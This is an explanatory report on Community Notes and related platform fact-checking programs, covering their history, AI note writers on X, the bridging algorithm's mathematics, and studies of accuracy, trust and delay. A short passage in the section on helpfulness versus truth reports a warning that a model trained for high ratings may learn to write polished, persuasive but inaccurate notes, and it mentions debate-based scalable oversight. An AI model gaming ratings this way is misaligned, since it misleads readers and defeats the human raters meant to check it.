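# Combining people and AI to judge disputed claims on large platforms

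## What does judging a disputed claim on a platform involve?

Social media platforms carry more disputed claims than any staff could check, and most large platforms attach corrections or context to some posts. Community Notes, a program on X (formerly Twitter), gives this work to volunteers. Some of them write notes, short texts with sources, about posts they consider misleading. Others rate the notes, and a note appears under the post for everyone once enough raters who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have built similar programs. Outsiders can study X's most closely because the company publishes the code, the notes and the ratings. AI systems have also written notes on X since September 2025, which raises the question of how much of the judging people still need to do and which people should do it.

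### History

In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the program's founders describe Wikipedia, which they had in mind as a model, as huge and fast, but with problems of trust and bias that they hoped to overcome. Twitter opened a US pilot under the name Birdwatch in January 2021. Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trace what followed in *Beyond Community Notes*. The pilot at first chose notes by majority vote and kept them on a separate site. In March 2022, a small random group of US users began to see notes on the posts themselves. Elon Musk bought the company that October, the program took its present name soon after, and notes became visible to users worldwide in December.

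YouTube announced a pilot in June 2024, Meta in January 2025 and TikTok, which calls its version Footnotes, in April 2025. All three companies say they started from X's published algorithm, but none publishes its own code or data. They also changed the division of labor. YouTube, for example, lets users write notes and pays outside parties to rate them.

Meta's announcement mattered most, because the company ended its US partnership with professional fact-checkers at the same time. Mark Zuckerberg called the fact-checkers "too politically biased", report Catalanello and Sanders (2025), writing for PolitiFact, one of the ten US partners. The head of PolitiFact's parent institute replied that "Facts are not censorship" and that Meta had always set the rules. Partnerships in other countries continued, but Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*,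 reports that the company has suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. The US midterms of November 2026 were the country's first nationwide vote since the switch.

On July 1, 2025, X announced a pilot for AI writers, automated accounts that propose notes through a public interface. In the announcement, which The Week (2025) reproduced, X promised "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." Developers' agents would first write practice notes out of public view, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Will Deploy AI to Write Community Notes, Expand Fact-Checking* (2025). X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by program staff Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026). By June 2026, a single AI writer, the Community Writer that the same team builds and runs, was producing 52% of the notes that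 X's users saw.

### What a user of X sees

Most people on X see a note only as a box of text under a post. Contributors, who volunteer for the program, also see notes still waiting for a decision. Mohammadi (2026) includes screenshots of both views. A contributor rates a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful and can add reasons, such as a missing source or biased language. If an AI wrote the note, purple text on the rating form discloses it.

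Every note has one of three statuses. A note with Helpful status (X calls it "Currently Rated Helpful") becomes visible to everyone. Not Helpful means that raters have rejected the note. Needs More Ratings means that the algorithm has not reached a decision, and the public does not see the note. According to DiResta (2026), in *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd*, 88% of all notes have this last status.

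The name "Needs More Ratings" is a little misleading. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) points out that the category includes two kinds of notes. Some have too few ratings. Others have dozens, perhaps mostly favorable, but the algorithm holds them back because the support comes from one political side. Ordinary readers can't see this difference or the dispute itself, so a post with fifty stalled notes looks the same to them as a post that nobody questioned.

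A note's status can also change as ratings come in, until X locks it after a set time. X states on its help page that its teams cannot edit notes, and that a post's author can ask for additional review if they object to a note. A post that receives a note stays up unless it breaks X's rules.

### One post, six steps

In the days after the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes to the count and that Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate, had received none of them. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that one account wrote the claim as "0/24,000", and that contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it, none of which appeared.

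Any system that deals with such a post has to carry out six steps. Someone or something must choose the post, find evidence, draft a correction, filter the drafts, decide whether a correction should appear, and display it. Five designs distribute these steps differently:

- Professional fact-checkers at outside organizations investigate claims, and the platform acts on their verdicts.
- A crowd of volunteers writes the notes and rates them.
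- In automated verification a model judges the claim and its answer appears with no human decision in between. This happens when someone replies to a post with "@grok is this true?" and X's chatbot answers.
- AI drafts notes and human raters decide. X now works this way, with human writers still taking part.
- People write the notes and AI summarizes or ranks them. Supernotes, a method that De and colleagues tried out on recruited participants, merges several proposed notes into one.

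| Step | Professional fact-checkers | Crowd | Automated verification | AI drafts, humans rate | AI summarizes or ranks human notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the post | Platform flags, fact-checker picks | Writers, helped by readers' requests | The reader who asks, or the platform | Model, from posts that readers questioned | Writers |
| Finding evidence | Journalists | Writers | Model | Model | Writers |
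| Drafting | Journalists | Writers | Model | Model | Writers, then a model that merges |
| Filtering drafts | The outlet's editorial standards | Almost nobody before rating | Model, if anyone | Other models, sometimes the operator | Model |
| Deciding | Fact-checker on the verdict, platform on the consequence | Raters, through the algorithm | Model | Raters, through the algorithm | Raters, or the model if its ranking is final |
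| Displaying | Platform | Platform | Platform | Platform | Platform |

A post that nobody selects for checking gets no correction, however good the later steps are. In Meta's partnership with fact-checkers, the company used user feedback and how fast posts spread to identify suspicious ones, and fact-checkers chose from those. Meta also exempted politicians. PolitiFact's sources on the Los Angeles rumor include a post by Anna Paulina Luna, a member of Congress, whose posts on Facebook would have been outside the program. On X, note writers may attach a note to any post they come across, so the choice depends on whom they follow. AI writers there work from feeds of posts that users have questioned or asked for notes on.

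No vote total had behaved as the "0/24,000" posts alleged. County records showed that Pratt had received votes. Lead Stories' *Ballot Drop Did NOT Give Spencer Pratt ZERO Out Of 24,000 Votes* (2026) quotes the June 5 post in which Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor, announced that his office had reviewed the records: "Each candidate received votes in every update." To find out why the numbers had looked wrong, PolitiFact (2026) asked the Associated Press, whose results page was the source of the screenshot, and learned that parts of the data had updated out of sync.

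A volunteer could have linked to Essayli's post within minutes, but an AI writer can't always access the same evidence. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) explains that state and local government sites and social platforms frequently block automated retrieval, and that reading posts on X costs money. The bot often has to wait until a reporter repeats what an official has already published.

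Drafting differs mostly in length. PolitiFact wrote an article with a ruling at the end. For a note on X, the instructions for developers set a limit of 280 characters and require a source link and a statement of whether the post is misleading.

Between drafting and deciding, a system can discard weak drafts. Human writers on X face little of this filtering, which is how about fifty notes on one rumor could end up competing for raters' attention. The Community Writer discards most of its own drafts before any person sees them, and DiResta approves each of the bot's notes by hand. A tool like Supernotes would also act at this stage, by merging the fifty notes into one. That might have helped if the problem had been attention spread across too many notes, but DiResta attributes it to raters being unable to agree on verifiable facts, and the same raters would have judged a better-worded summary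 of those facts.

The designs differ most at the deciding step. PolitiFact rated the claim False on its own authority. On X, human and AI writers both submitted notes, but neither had any say in the outcome, so it was the same for both. Automated verification would have given an answer at once, but its answer depends on what someone asks. During the same count, the activist Robby Starbuck posted that ChatGPT could not find "a single example" of a third-placed candidate surging into second days after an election, and offered this as a sign of corruption. The Washington Examiner's *Voter fraud or a 'red mirage'?* observes that users who made such arguments presented no proof of wrongdoing. A chatbot's failure to find a precedent is weak evidence that none exists, and it is not evidence of fraud.

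The platform always controls how a judgment is displayed. X puts a Helpful note under the post and every reshare, and says it does not demote the post. After a fact-checker's verdict, Meta reduced the post's distribution, warned people who tried to share it, and used AI to find copies and attach the same fact-check to them. In its current notes program, Meta asks contributors whether a note also belongs on nearly identical posts.

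### Error and capture

A system can err by showing a wrong or needless note, or by showing a correct and needed note late or not at all. The Los Angeles case is an error of the second kind. It is easy to reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a platform could avoid showing any wrong notes by showing no notes at all. A bad draft counts as an error only if it is shown. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-written note that placed an event of September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", but the raters kept it from appearing.

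The definition should include delay because a late note cannot reach people who have already read the post and moved on. X and Meta notify users who replied to, liked or reposted a post when it later receives a note, but Lloyd and colleagues found no platform that notifies everyone who saw it. Professional fact-checking also has delays. Musk amplified the Los Angeles rumor on June 4, and PolitiFact was still exchanging emails with the Associated Press on June 8.

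Capture is a different kind of failure, in which one party gains lasting control over which corrections appear. A captured system might make few errors on most subjects and still protect the controlling party on the subjects that party cares about. Four parties are in a position to attempt capture.

Raters are the most obvious group that might control the outcome. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post by an account named Shadow of Ezra. The note reached Helpful status about three hours after a writer proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it as not helpful, and after about a day it had lost the status. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and another one. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but does not prove it, and changing one note's status is far from lasting control.

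The platform can steer the result by writing the scoring rule, choosing which posts are eligible, or supplying the notes. According to DiResta, the six accounts that run on X's Community Writer wrote 55% of all Helpful notes in September 2026, although human raters still had to approve each one. The supplier of the AI model could also steer the result, since a change in training can slant thousands of drafts at once. X is both platform and supplier, because the Community Writer drafts notes with versions of Grok, the company's own model.

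Whoever controls the sources also influences the notes, but less visibly. An AI writer can cite only what it can open, so an agency that blocks bots or stops publishing keeps evidence out of every AI-written note on its subject. In 2020 CISA, the US agency that works with election officials, ran a public page that answered viral voting rumors. In an account of the bot, DiResta treats this kind of source as highly useful.

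### Why "helpful" does not mean "true"

X deliberately asks raters whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true. A scoring rule called the bridging algorithm then favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom are on X's team, argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that people trust notes because of who evaluates them, regardless of who wrote them. The founders' first idea was simply to show readers a reasonable note and let them draw their own conclusion.

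The two properties overlap. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the COVID-19 and vaccine notes they examined entirely accurate. But that is one subject, with an unusually large published literature, and the two properties do not always occur together. The notes on the Los Angeles count were accurate but did not get enough support from both camps. A note can also be accurate but pointless, and R Street Institute found that raters criticized AI-written notes most often for being unnecessary. Other notes are useful without testing a claim, a distinction Mantzarlis (2026) makes in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* about notes on Meta's platforms during the midterms.

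The worrying case is a false note that raters find helpful. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to earn high ratings may learn to write neutral-sounding, well-sourced notes that persuade people whether or not the notes are accurate. Raters caught the bot that was wrong about who was president, but almost anyone would have. A volunteer would find it much harder to catch a misread statistic from the third source in a polished note.

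AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people judge AI work they could not reliably check on their own. Li and colleagues suggest one such method for notes, in which one AI attacks a note, another defends it, and the human rater judges.

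## How does a bridging algorithm turn ratings into a decision?

When the Birdwatch pilot still chose notes by vote, a note was shown only if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Under a rule like that, a group that supplies most of the ratings can get its notes shown without anyone else's support. X's bridging algorithm replaces the vote with a statistical model that estimates how much of a note's support comes from its raters' viewpoints and scores the note on the rest. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues published the model in *Birdwatch* (2022) while working at Twitter, and it is still the core of X's system.

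### The model

The model predicts every rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The algorithm treats each rating as a number, with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The global mean reflects how readily raters overall call notes helpful. The rater intercept measures one person's leniency. It is positive for someone who finds most notes helpful and negative for a harsh rater.

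The two factors represent viewpoint by placing each rater and each note on the same line, with zero in the middle. The product of their factors is positive when a rater and a note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The note intercept is the support that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

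The only input is who rated which note and how, so nobody has to label raters as left or right. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together on the line, which is largely political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared X's rater factors with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that they follow the left-right divide. In X's data, negative values go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive values with right-leaning ones, but the sign is arbitrary because flipping every factor would leave all the predictions unchanged.

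To find the numbers, a computer adjusts them step by step until this total is as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other two penalize numbers far from zero, which statisticians do to keep a model from overfitting sparse data. Here the penalties are also much of the reason the algorithm favors notes with support across viewpoints. The penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a factor of the same size, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint where it can and raises a note's intercept only when viewpoint doesn't explain the note's support.

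Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance deliberately because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one, given the "risks to our community and reputation". Since 2022, the model has been set to risk missing good notes rather than showing bad ones.

Under the basic display rule, a note becomes eligible for Helpful status if its helpfulness score is at least about 0.40 and its factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The 0.40 threshold has not changed since 2022. Both the threshold and the factor range appear in *sourcecode/scoring/mf_group_scorer.py* in X's published scoring code.

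In 2022, the algorithm rejected a note as Not Helpful if its score was −0.08 or below. The newer code sets the threshold at −0.05 minus 0.8 times the absolute value of the note's factor, so a note with a factor of 0.5 has to fall to −0.45. A note that divides raters is therefore hard to reject as well as hard to accept, which probably helps explain why so many notes stay in Needs More Ratings.

### A worked example

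Suppose raters form two camps, with rater factors fixed at −1 and +1. All rater intercepts are 0 and the global mean is 0.2. This example leaves out the penalties for now.

Everyone in both camps rates a first note 1, so the note's intercept and factor must account for the remaining 0.8 in each camp. For the +1 camp, the intercept plus the factor must equal 0.8, and for the −1 camp, the intercept minus the factor must equal 0.8. The only solution is an intercept of 0.8 and a factor of 0, so the note meets both conditions.

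The +1 camp gives a second note a rating of 1, and the −1 camp gives it 0. Intercept plus factor must then equal 0.8, and intercept minus factor must equal −0.2. The intercept is therefore 0.3 and the factor is 0.5, so the note misses the threshold. The relative size of the camps doesn't change this result. If 90 of 100 raters belong to the +1 camp, 90% of the ratings are helpful, which would have satisfied the pilot's old rule, but the intercept is still 0.3.

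Only the +1 camp rates a third note, and all of its members rate it 1. This leaves a single equation, intercept plus factor equals 0.8, which infinitely many pairs satisfy. The algorithm chooses the pair with the smallest total penalty. Because the intercept penalty is five times the factor penalty, the factor in that pair is five times as large as the intercept, which is about 0.13. A thousand more helpful ratings from the same camp would not change the intercept.

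| Ratings | Helpfulness score (note intercept) | Note factor | Clears the basic rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps rate the note 1 | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| One camp rates it 1, the other 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| Only one camp rates it, all 1 | 0.13 | 0.67 | No |

If one rater from the −1 camp joins the five from the +1 camp in the third case and also rates the note 1, the score with penalties included rises from 0.13 to 0.77. Viewpoint can't explain approval from both ends of the line, so the fit has to raise the intercept. A bridging algorithm should respond this way, but it means the score can depend heavily on a single rating and on whether the model has placed that rater correctly. Real raters are spread along the line and their positions are estimates, so the effect is rarely this clear-cut.

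### Why few ratings pull the score toward zero

The penalty on a note's intercept is the same whether the note has five ratings or five thousand, but the squared errors add up with every rating. When a note has only a few ratings, the penalty therefore has more influence relative to the data and keeps the intercept closer to zero.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, express a note's score as a fraction. The numerator is the sum of the remainders left after subtracting the global mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint from each rating. The denominator is the number of ratings plus the penalty. For the first note in the example, every remainder is 0.8, so one rating would give a score of 0.8 / 1.15, or about 0.70. Five ratings would give about 0.78, and with more ratings the score approaches 0.80.

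Notes with few ratings do much worse in practice. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) rescored notes using only the ratings of people who had rated every note on the same post, which left about eight ratings per note. The average score of human-written notes fell from 0.24 in the full data to 0.18, and the share with Helpful status fell from 18% to under 2%.

Li and Bakker attribute the lower scores to the smaller number of ratings. But the fraction above predicts a reduction of only about 2% at eight ratings, so the penalty on the note's own intercept can't be the whole explanation. The model may also have had less data about each rater, which would let the less heavily penalized factors account for more of the support.

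The penalties also keep a new contributor's factor near zero, so the model treats the person as neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate otherwise. A neutral rater's approval counts heavily, because viewpoint can't account for it. If the sixth rater in the example had a factor of 0 instead of −1, the score would still rise from 0.13 to about 0.70. Goyal and colleagues call this default "both a strength and a vulnerability". Without it, the estimated positions of occasional raters would be mostly noise. The 2022 version ignored anyone with fewer than ten ratings, which limits the vulnerability somewhat.

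Missing ratings seem to make the algorithm withhold many notes that deserve to be shown. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings, for which they knew every note's true score. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld 1.3% of deserving notes. It therefore seems to work well with complete data, but no platform will ever have complete data. In larger simulations that copied the pattern of real ratings, in which raters cover less than 1% of all possible pairings with notes, the algorithm withheld more than 40% of deserving notes in every condition tested, even though all the raters were honest. These simulations also had a wider spread of note quality, so sparse ratings may not account for the entire difference.

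### Why there is only one line

X's model gives each rater a single position, although people disagree about more than left and right. Wojcik and colleagues had 124,241 ratings from 3,261 people after removing notes and raters with too little data. With that data, a second dimension only reduced the typical error on ratings outside the fitted data from 0.076 to 0.073, and it made the results harder to interpret and reproduce, so they used one. They expected to add more dimensions as the program grew.

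In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings from more than a million raters, about 1,700 times as many ratings as in 2022. They report that every scorer in X's system still uses one factor, but they tried two. The first was again left-right politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. Adding the second factor improved predictions of ratings they had kept out of the fit, while a third added little.

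Suppose two conservatives, only one of whom trusts public health agencies, both find a note about vaccines helpful. They agree across a real divide, but the model places them at the same point on a single political line, so it does not count their agreement as bridging.

Andreou and Sirivianos also looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X had shown 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral on it. Adding a second factor to the model would not by itself get these divisive notes shown, because their helpfulness scores were as low with two factors as with one. Some of them may just be worse notes. Bridging could also justify withholding them, since people at one end of the second divide tend to reject them. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether they should be shown.

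Goyal and colleagues defend using a single line. They point out that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in the US Congress, and that extra factors could pick up noise because a typical rater has rated under 1% of notes. The concern about noise is reasonable, but the successful predictions on withheld ratings partly answer it. The comparison with Congress is weaker. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work by Aldrich and colleagues showing that votes can line up along the party split even if legislators differ on several underlying issues.

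### From score to status

X uses several versions of the basic model to decide a note's status. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the program's ranking guide, describes how these versions apply the same logic to different slices of the ratings. A Core model covers countries where the program is well established, an Expansion model covers countries where it is newer, and Topic models cover particular subjects. The code also sets up models for separate groups of contributors. A group's model scores a note only if a member of the group wrote it and at least 80% of its ratings come from the group.

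The Core model runs twice, with a rater filter in between. In the 2022 version, the first run gave notes provisional statuses, and the filter then removed anyone whose early ratings matched those statuses less than 66% of the time. Only early ratings counted, to make it harder to earn a good record by copying outcomes that were already public. Raters who had also written notes had to meet a standard for their own notes. Together, the two requirements removed roughly half of all raters and ratings before the second run produced the final scores.

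The filter keeps careless and hostile raters from influencing the result. It also compares raters with the algorithm's own first answer, so someone who correctly disagrees with both camps can look like someone who rates at random. The Topic models omit the filter because it would remove too much of their smaller datasets.

Other rules deal with weaknesses visible in the worked example. A single rater from the opposite camp can raise a note's score sharply, so the scoring code now includes a minimum of four net helpful ratings from the minority side. X can also give a note Not Helpful status even if its score is above the usual cut-off, provided that at least three raters on each side have rated it and both sides mostly dislike it.

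One rule comes closer to checking accuracy, though it still relies on what raters believe. Raters can give "incorrect" as a reason for rejecting a note, and another model estimates how likely each rater is to do so. If that reason is surprisingly common among raters who would not normally choose it for such a note, the algorithm requires a higher score to show the note, or blocks it entirely if the signal is strong enough.

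X also stabilizes statuses, which keeps a settled note from changing status because of new ratings on other notes. Those ratings can shift the note's score slightly and push it across the threshold, because the model estimates all its numbers together. In December 2024, X extended stabilization to notes decided by the Expansion model. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticism that notes appear too slowly led X to announce a pilot of a new way to aggregate scores in November 2025.

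The basic model still tracks the results closely, even with so many additions. Andreou and Sirivianos compared an earlier one-factor refit with X's actual decisions. In randomly chosen pairs of one Helpful and one Not Helpful note, the Helpful note scored higher 99.3% of the time. This fell to 88% when they compared Helpful notes with all others, including undecided ones, so the extra rules probably matter most for notes with middling scores.

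Such checks take fairly little computing time. Andreou and Sirivianos needed about three hours on one graphics processor for their largest fit. X releases new data daily and exports its internal scoring code whenever it deploys an update.

### The case for bridging

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) places the idea in a broader theory. It defines bridging systems as those that increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, including some recommender systems and facilitated group discussions. In the paper's account, a social media feed allocates limited attention, so it always favors some posts over others, and its designer has to choose what to favor. Ranking by engagement favors posts that get a reaction, while bridging-based ranking favors posts that people on different sides value.

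According to this theory, bridging reduces division and makes disagreement more productive. The theory doesn't address accuracy, so using a bridging algorithm to choose corrections needs a further justification. The usual one is that people are most likely to excuse errors that favor their own side. A false note that favors one camp needs approval from the other, whose members have a strong motive to look for the error. Bridging therefore gives some protection against partisan errors, provided that the other camp reads the note and can recognize the mistake.

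In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues tested their model by showing misleading posts, some with notes and some without, to 7,387 Twitter users who were not contributors. People who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw no note. For notes chosen under the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Readers also found the model's notes more helpful than those from the baseline methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

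These results favor bridging, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The December survey used only 38 notes, and the team also used it to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. A second survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 found a 26% reduction for the chosen model. That survey also included notes that scored too low to be shown publicly, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

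In a later experiment on the platform, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. This is good evidence that notes change behavior. But the experiment compared notes with no notes, so it doesn't show whether bridging selects notes better than a vote would.

### Does agreement establish truth?

The main objection to bridging is that opposing camps can agree on a false note or fail to agree on a true one. A correct note can fail because one camp refuses to accept it, as happened with the Los Angeles vote count. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that, for this reason, X under-moderates polarizing content by design.

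A false note can also score as high as a true one if both camps approve of it. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged from the start that large groups may approve of a misleading note because it fits what they already believe. Bridging helps when the camps make different mistakes. If they share a misconception, or if neither knows enough about the subject to notice an error, approval from both adds little evidence that the note is true.

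Defenders reply that a correction also needs legitimacy. The founders told Asterisk that many people did not want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading, and that a label people consider biased is unlikely to inform them. On this view, the only realistic alternative to requiring agreement is to let some authority decide, and much of the audience will reject that authority however accurate it is.

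The surveys support part of this reply. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how much the notes changed their agreement with the posts, as one would hope from a process that both sides accept. But the notes chosen by the 84% rule in December had also informed people, though less. A note can be useful without satisfying a bridging algorithm, and readers lose information whenever the algorithm withholds an accurate one.

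Legitimacy is also a better reason for withholding disputed notes than for showing false ones. X calibrated its algorithm on notes by human writers, as Li and colleagues point out, and it may be less reliable for notes that a model has optimized for high scores. If a false note is shown, the approval of both camps makes the error worse, because it gives readers who would normally be suspicious of a correction a reason to trust this one.

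## How well do people do without AI?

Most research on Community Notes uses data from before the program allowed AI writers, so it shows fairly well what volunteers can do on their own. The notes that X shows are usually accurate, and they make people less likely to share a misleading post. But most posts with a proposed note never have one shown publicly, and many notes appear after most of the sharing is over. Professional fact-checkers also struggle with speed and volume, and volunteers partly rely on their work.

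### Accuracy

Researchers usually measure crowds against professional fact-checkers. In laboratory experiments, groups of as few as 15 laypeople identified misinformation as accurately as professionals, according to research summarized in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025). One layperson's judgment is often unreliable, but *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) explains that combining the judgments of a varied group can cancel out individual errors. Experiments that use professionals' verdicts as the standard can't show when the professionals were wrong.

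Results from X are similar. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies and describes substantial agreement between contributors and professionals. However, contributors tend to choose posts by influential accounts, while professionals more often check posts by less influential ones.

The most detailed test of real notes is the study of vaccine notes by Allen and colleagues. They found 657 vaccine notes from the year beginning in December 2022, according to The Washington Times (2024), and drew a random sample of 205. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. The reviewers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. They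 also rated the notes' sources. According to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024), 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources, 44% moderately credible ones and 7% sources of low credibility.

This is strong evidence that volunteers can be accurate on a technical subject. But Allen and colleagues sampled notes, so their result doesn't cover false vaccine claims that no note addressed, and those claims may be harder to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) found that raters tend to avoid claims that take effort to check. It used vaccine claims as a stress test because raters should be most motivated to make the effort on such an emotional subject. The high accuracy of vaccine notes may therefore partly reflect which claims volunteers take on. This evidence is weakened by the fact that survey participants, not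 actual raters, judged how difficult each claim was.

### Trust

Platforms often justify replacing professional fact-checkers with volunteers by saying that the public distrusts the professionals. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that fact-checkers are biased.

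*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) tested whether people trust volunteers more than expert fact-checkers. The researchers showed 36 posts, half of them misleading, to 1,810 Americans. One group saw only the posts. The other groups saw each misleading post with either a flag attributed to expert fact-checkers, the same kind of flag attributed to the community, or a real note from X that explained the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their trust in the notes at 0.63 on average, compared with 0.59 for the expert flags and 0.57 for the community flags. The notes also helped people recognize misleading posts more than either kind of flag did.

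Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that the notes earned more trust mainly because they gave reasons. When the flags had no explanation attached, people trusted the expert flag slightly more, and even Trump supporters did not trust the community flag more. This suggests that the public does not trust volunteers more than experts, although people often read the result that way. The study did not test a short explanation written by experts, which might have done as well as the notes or better. Raters with different views had already approved all the notes in the experiment, so a typical proposed note would probably earn less trust. Truong and colleagues cite another study in which people regarded lay volunteers as less legitimate moderators than experts.

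### How much a note reduces sharing

A note's effect is hard to measure because sharing slows on every post as it ages. Researchers have to estimate how the same post would have spread without the note.

Slaughter and colleagues built a separate comparison for each post with a note. They took posts with proposed notes that X had never shown, and weighted them so that their combined history of views, likes, replies and reposts matched that of the noted post up to the moment its note appeared. Any difference after that moment is the estimated effect. Chuai and colleagues paired each noted post with one similar post that had no visible note. They compared how much reposting of the two posts changed between the four hours before the note appeared and the twelve hours after it.

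| | Slaughter and colleagues | Chuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts studied | 40,078 | 237,180 |
| Posts with a visible note | 6,757 | 36,082 |
| Period | March to June 2023 | October 2022 to June 2024 |
| Change in reposts after the note | −46.1% | −61.2% |
| Change in total reposts | −11.6% | −14.9% |

The two estimates of the effect after a note appears are closer than they look. Slaughter and colleagues compared theirs with monthly estimates from an earlier version of Chuai and colleagues' study, which ranged from 45.6% to 55.2% for March to June 2023. Chuai and colleagues found that the effect grew in the months after the program's launch, so their longer study period probably explains much of the difference.

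Neither team could assign notes at random, so the comparison posts might differ from the noted ones in ways that affect sharing. For example, a post whose notes all failed may have been less misleading. To check for this, Slaughter and colleagues repeated the analysis with only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, and their conclusions held. Both teams also ran placebo tests and found no effect where there should have been none. Together with the experiment that Wojcik and colleagues ran on the platform, these checks make a convincing case that notes reduce sharing.

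In the data of Slaughter and colleagues, likes fell by 44.1% after a note appeared on a post, but views fell by only 13.5%. Most people who would have seen the post still see it, with a note attached. Some people also delete their posts after a note appears. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the 0.40 threshold for being shown, and found that a visible note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%.

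These studies can't show whether fewer people believe the claim, since some users may only have become reluctant to repost it in public. They also don't show whether a post without a note looks more credible once readers are used to seeing notes on other posts. Slaughter and colleagues say they could not test this.

There is no equally good estimate of the effect of labels based on professional fact-checks. Chuai and colleagues cite internal data suggesting that Meta's labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%. Meta also claimed that later sharing fell by about 80% when it both labeled a post and showed it to fewer people. These figures come from the company and the methods differ, but they suggest that notes work about as well as professional labels and that showing a post to fewer people reduces sharing further.

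### Delay

Notes usually appear late, so they reduce a post's total reposts by much less than they reduce reposts made after the note appears. Slaughter and colleagues divided the posts with notes into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear.

| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
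| 23 to 47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Posts in the group with the slowest notes gained 13.6% more new views and 27.0% more new replies than expected, so a very late note may draw attention to a post that people had stopped reading. Slaughter and colleagues caution that posts with fast and slow notes may differ in other ways.

Chuai and colleagues found that a typical post in their data got half of the reposts from its first 36 hours within 5.75 hours. Only 13.5% of Helpful notes appeared before that point. In a simulation in which every note appeared two hours after the post, total reposts fell by 52.3%, more than three times the actual reduction. If the notes appeared more than 24 hours after the post, the reduction was no longer statistically significant.

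Estimates of the delay vary because researchers measure it differently. Mohammadi and colleagues report an average of 26 hours from a note's creation to Helpful status, using data up to January 2025. Chuai and colleagues count from the post's publication and find a mean of 62.9 hours and a median of 18.1 hours. The mean is higher because a few notes take many days.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that from January to March 2025, successful notes took a median of 15 hours and 17 minutes from the post's publication and 4 hours and 47 minutes from the note's submission. On a typical post, more time therefore seems to pass before someone writes the successful note than while raters consider it, so faster drafting would address the larger part of the delay.

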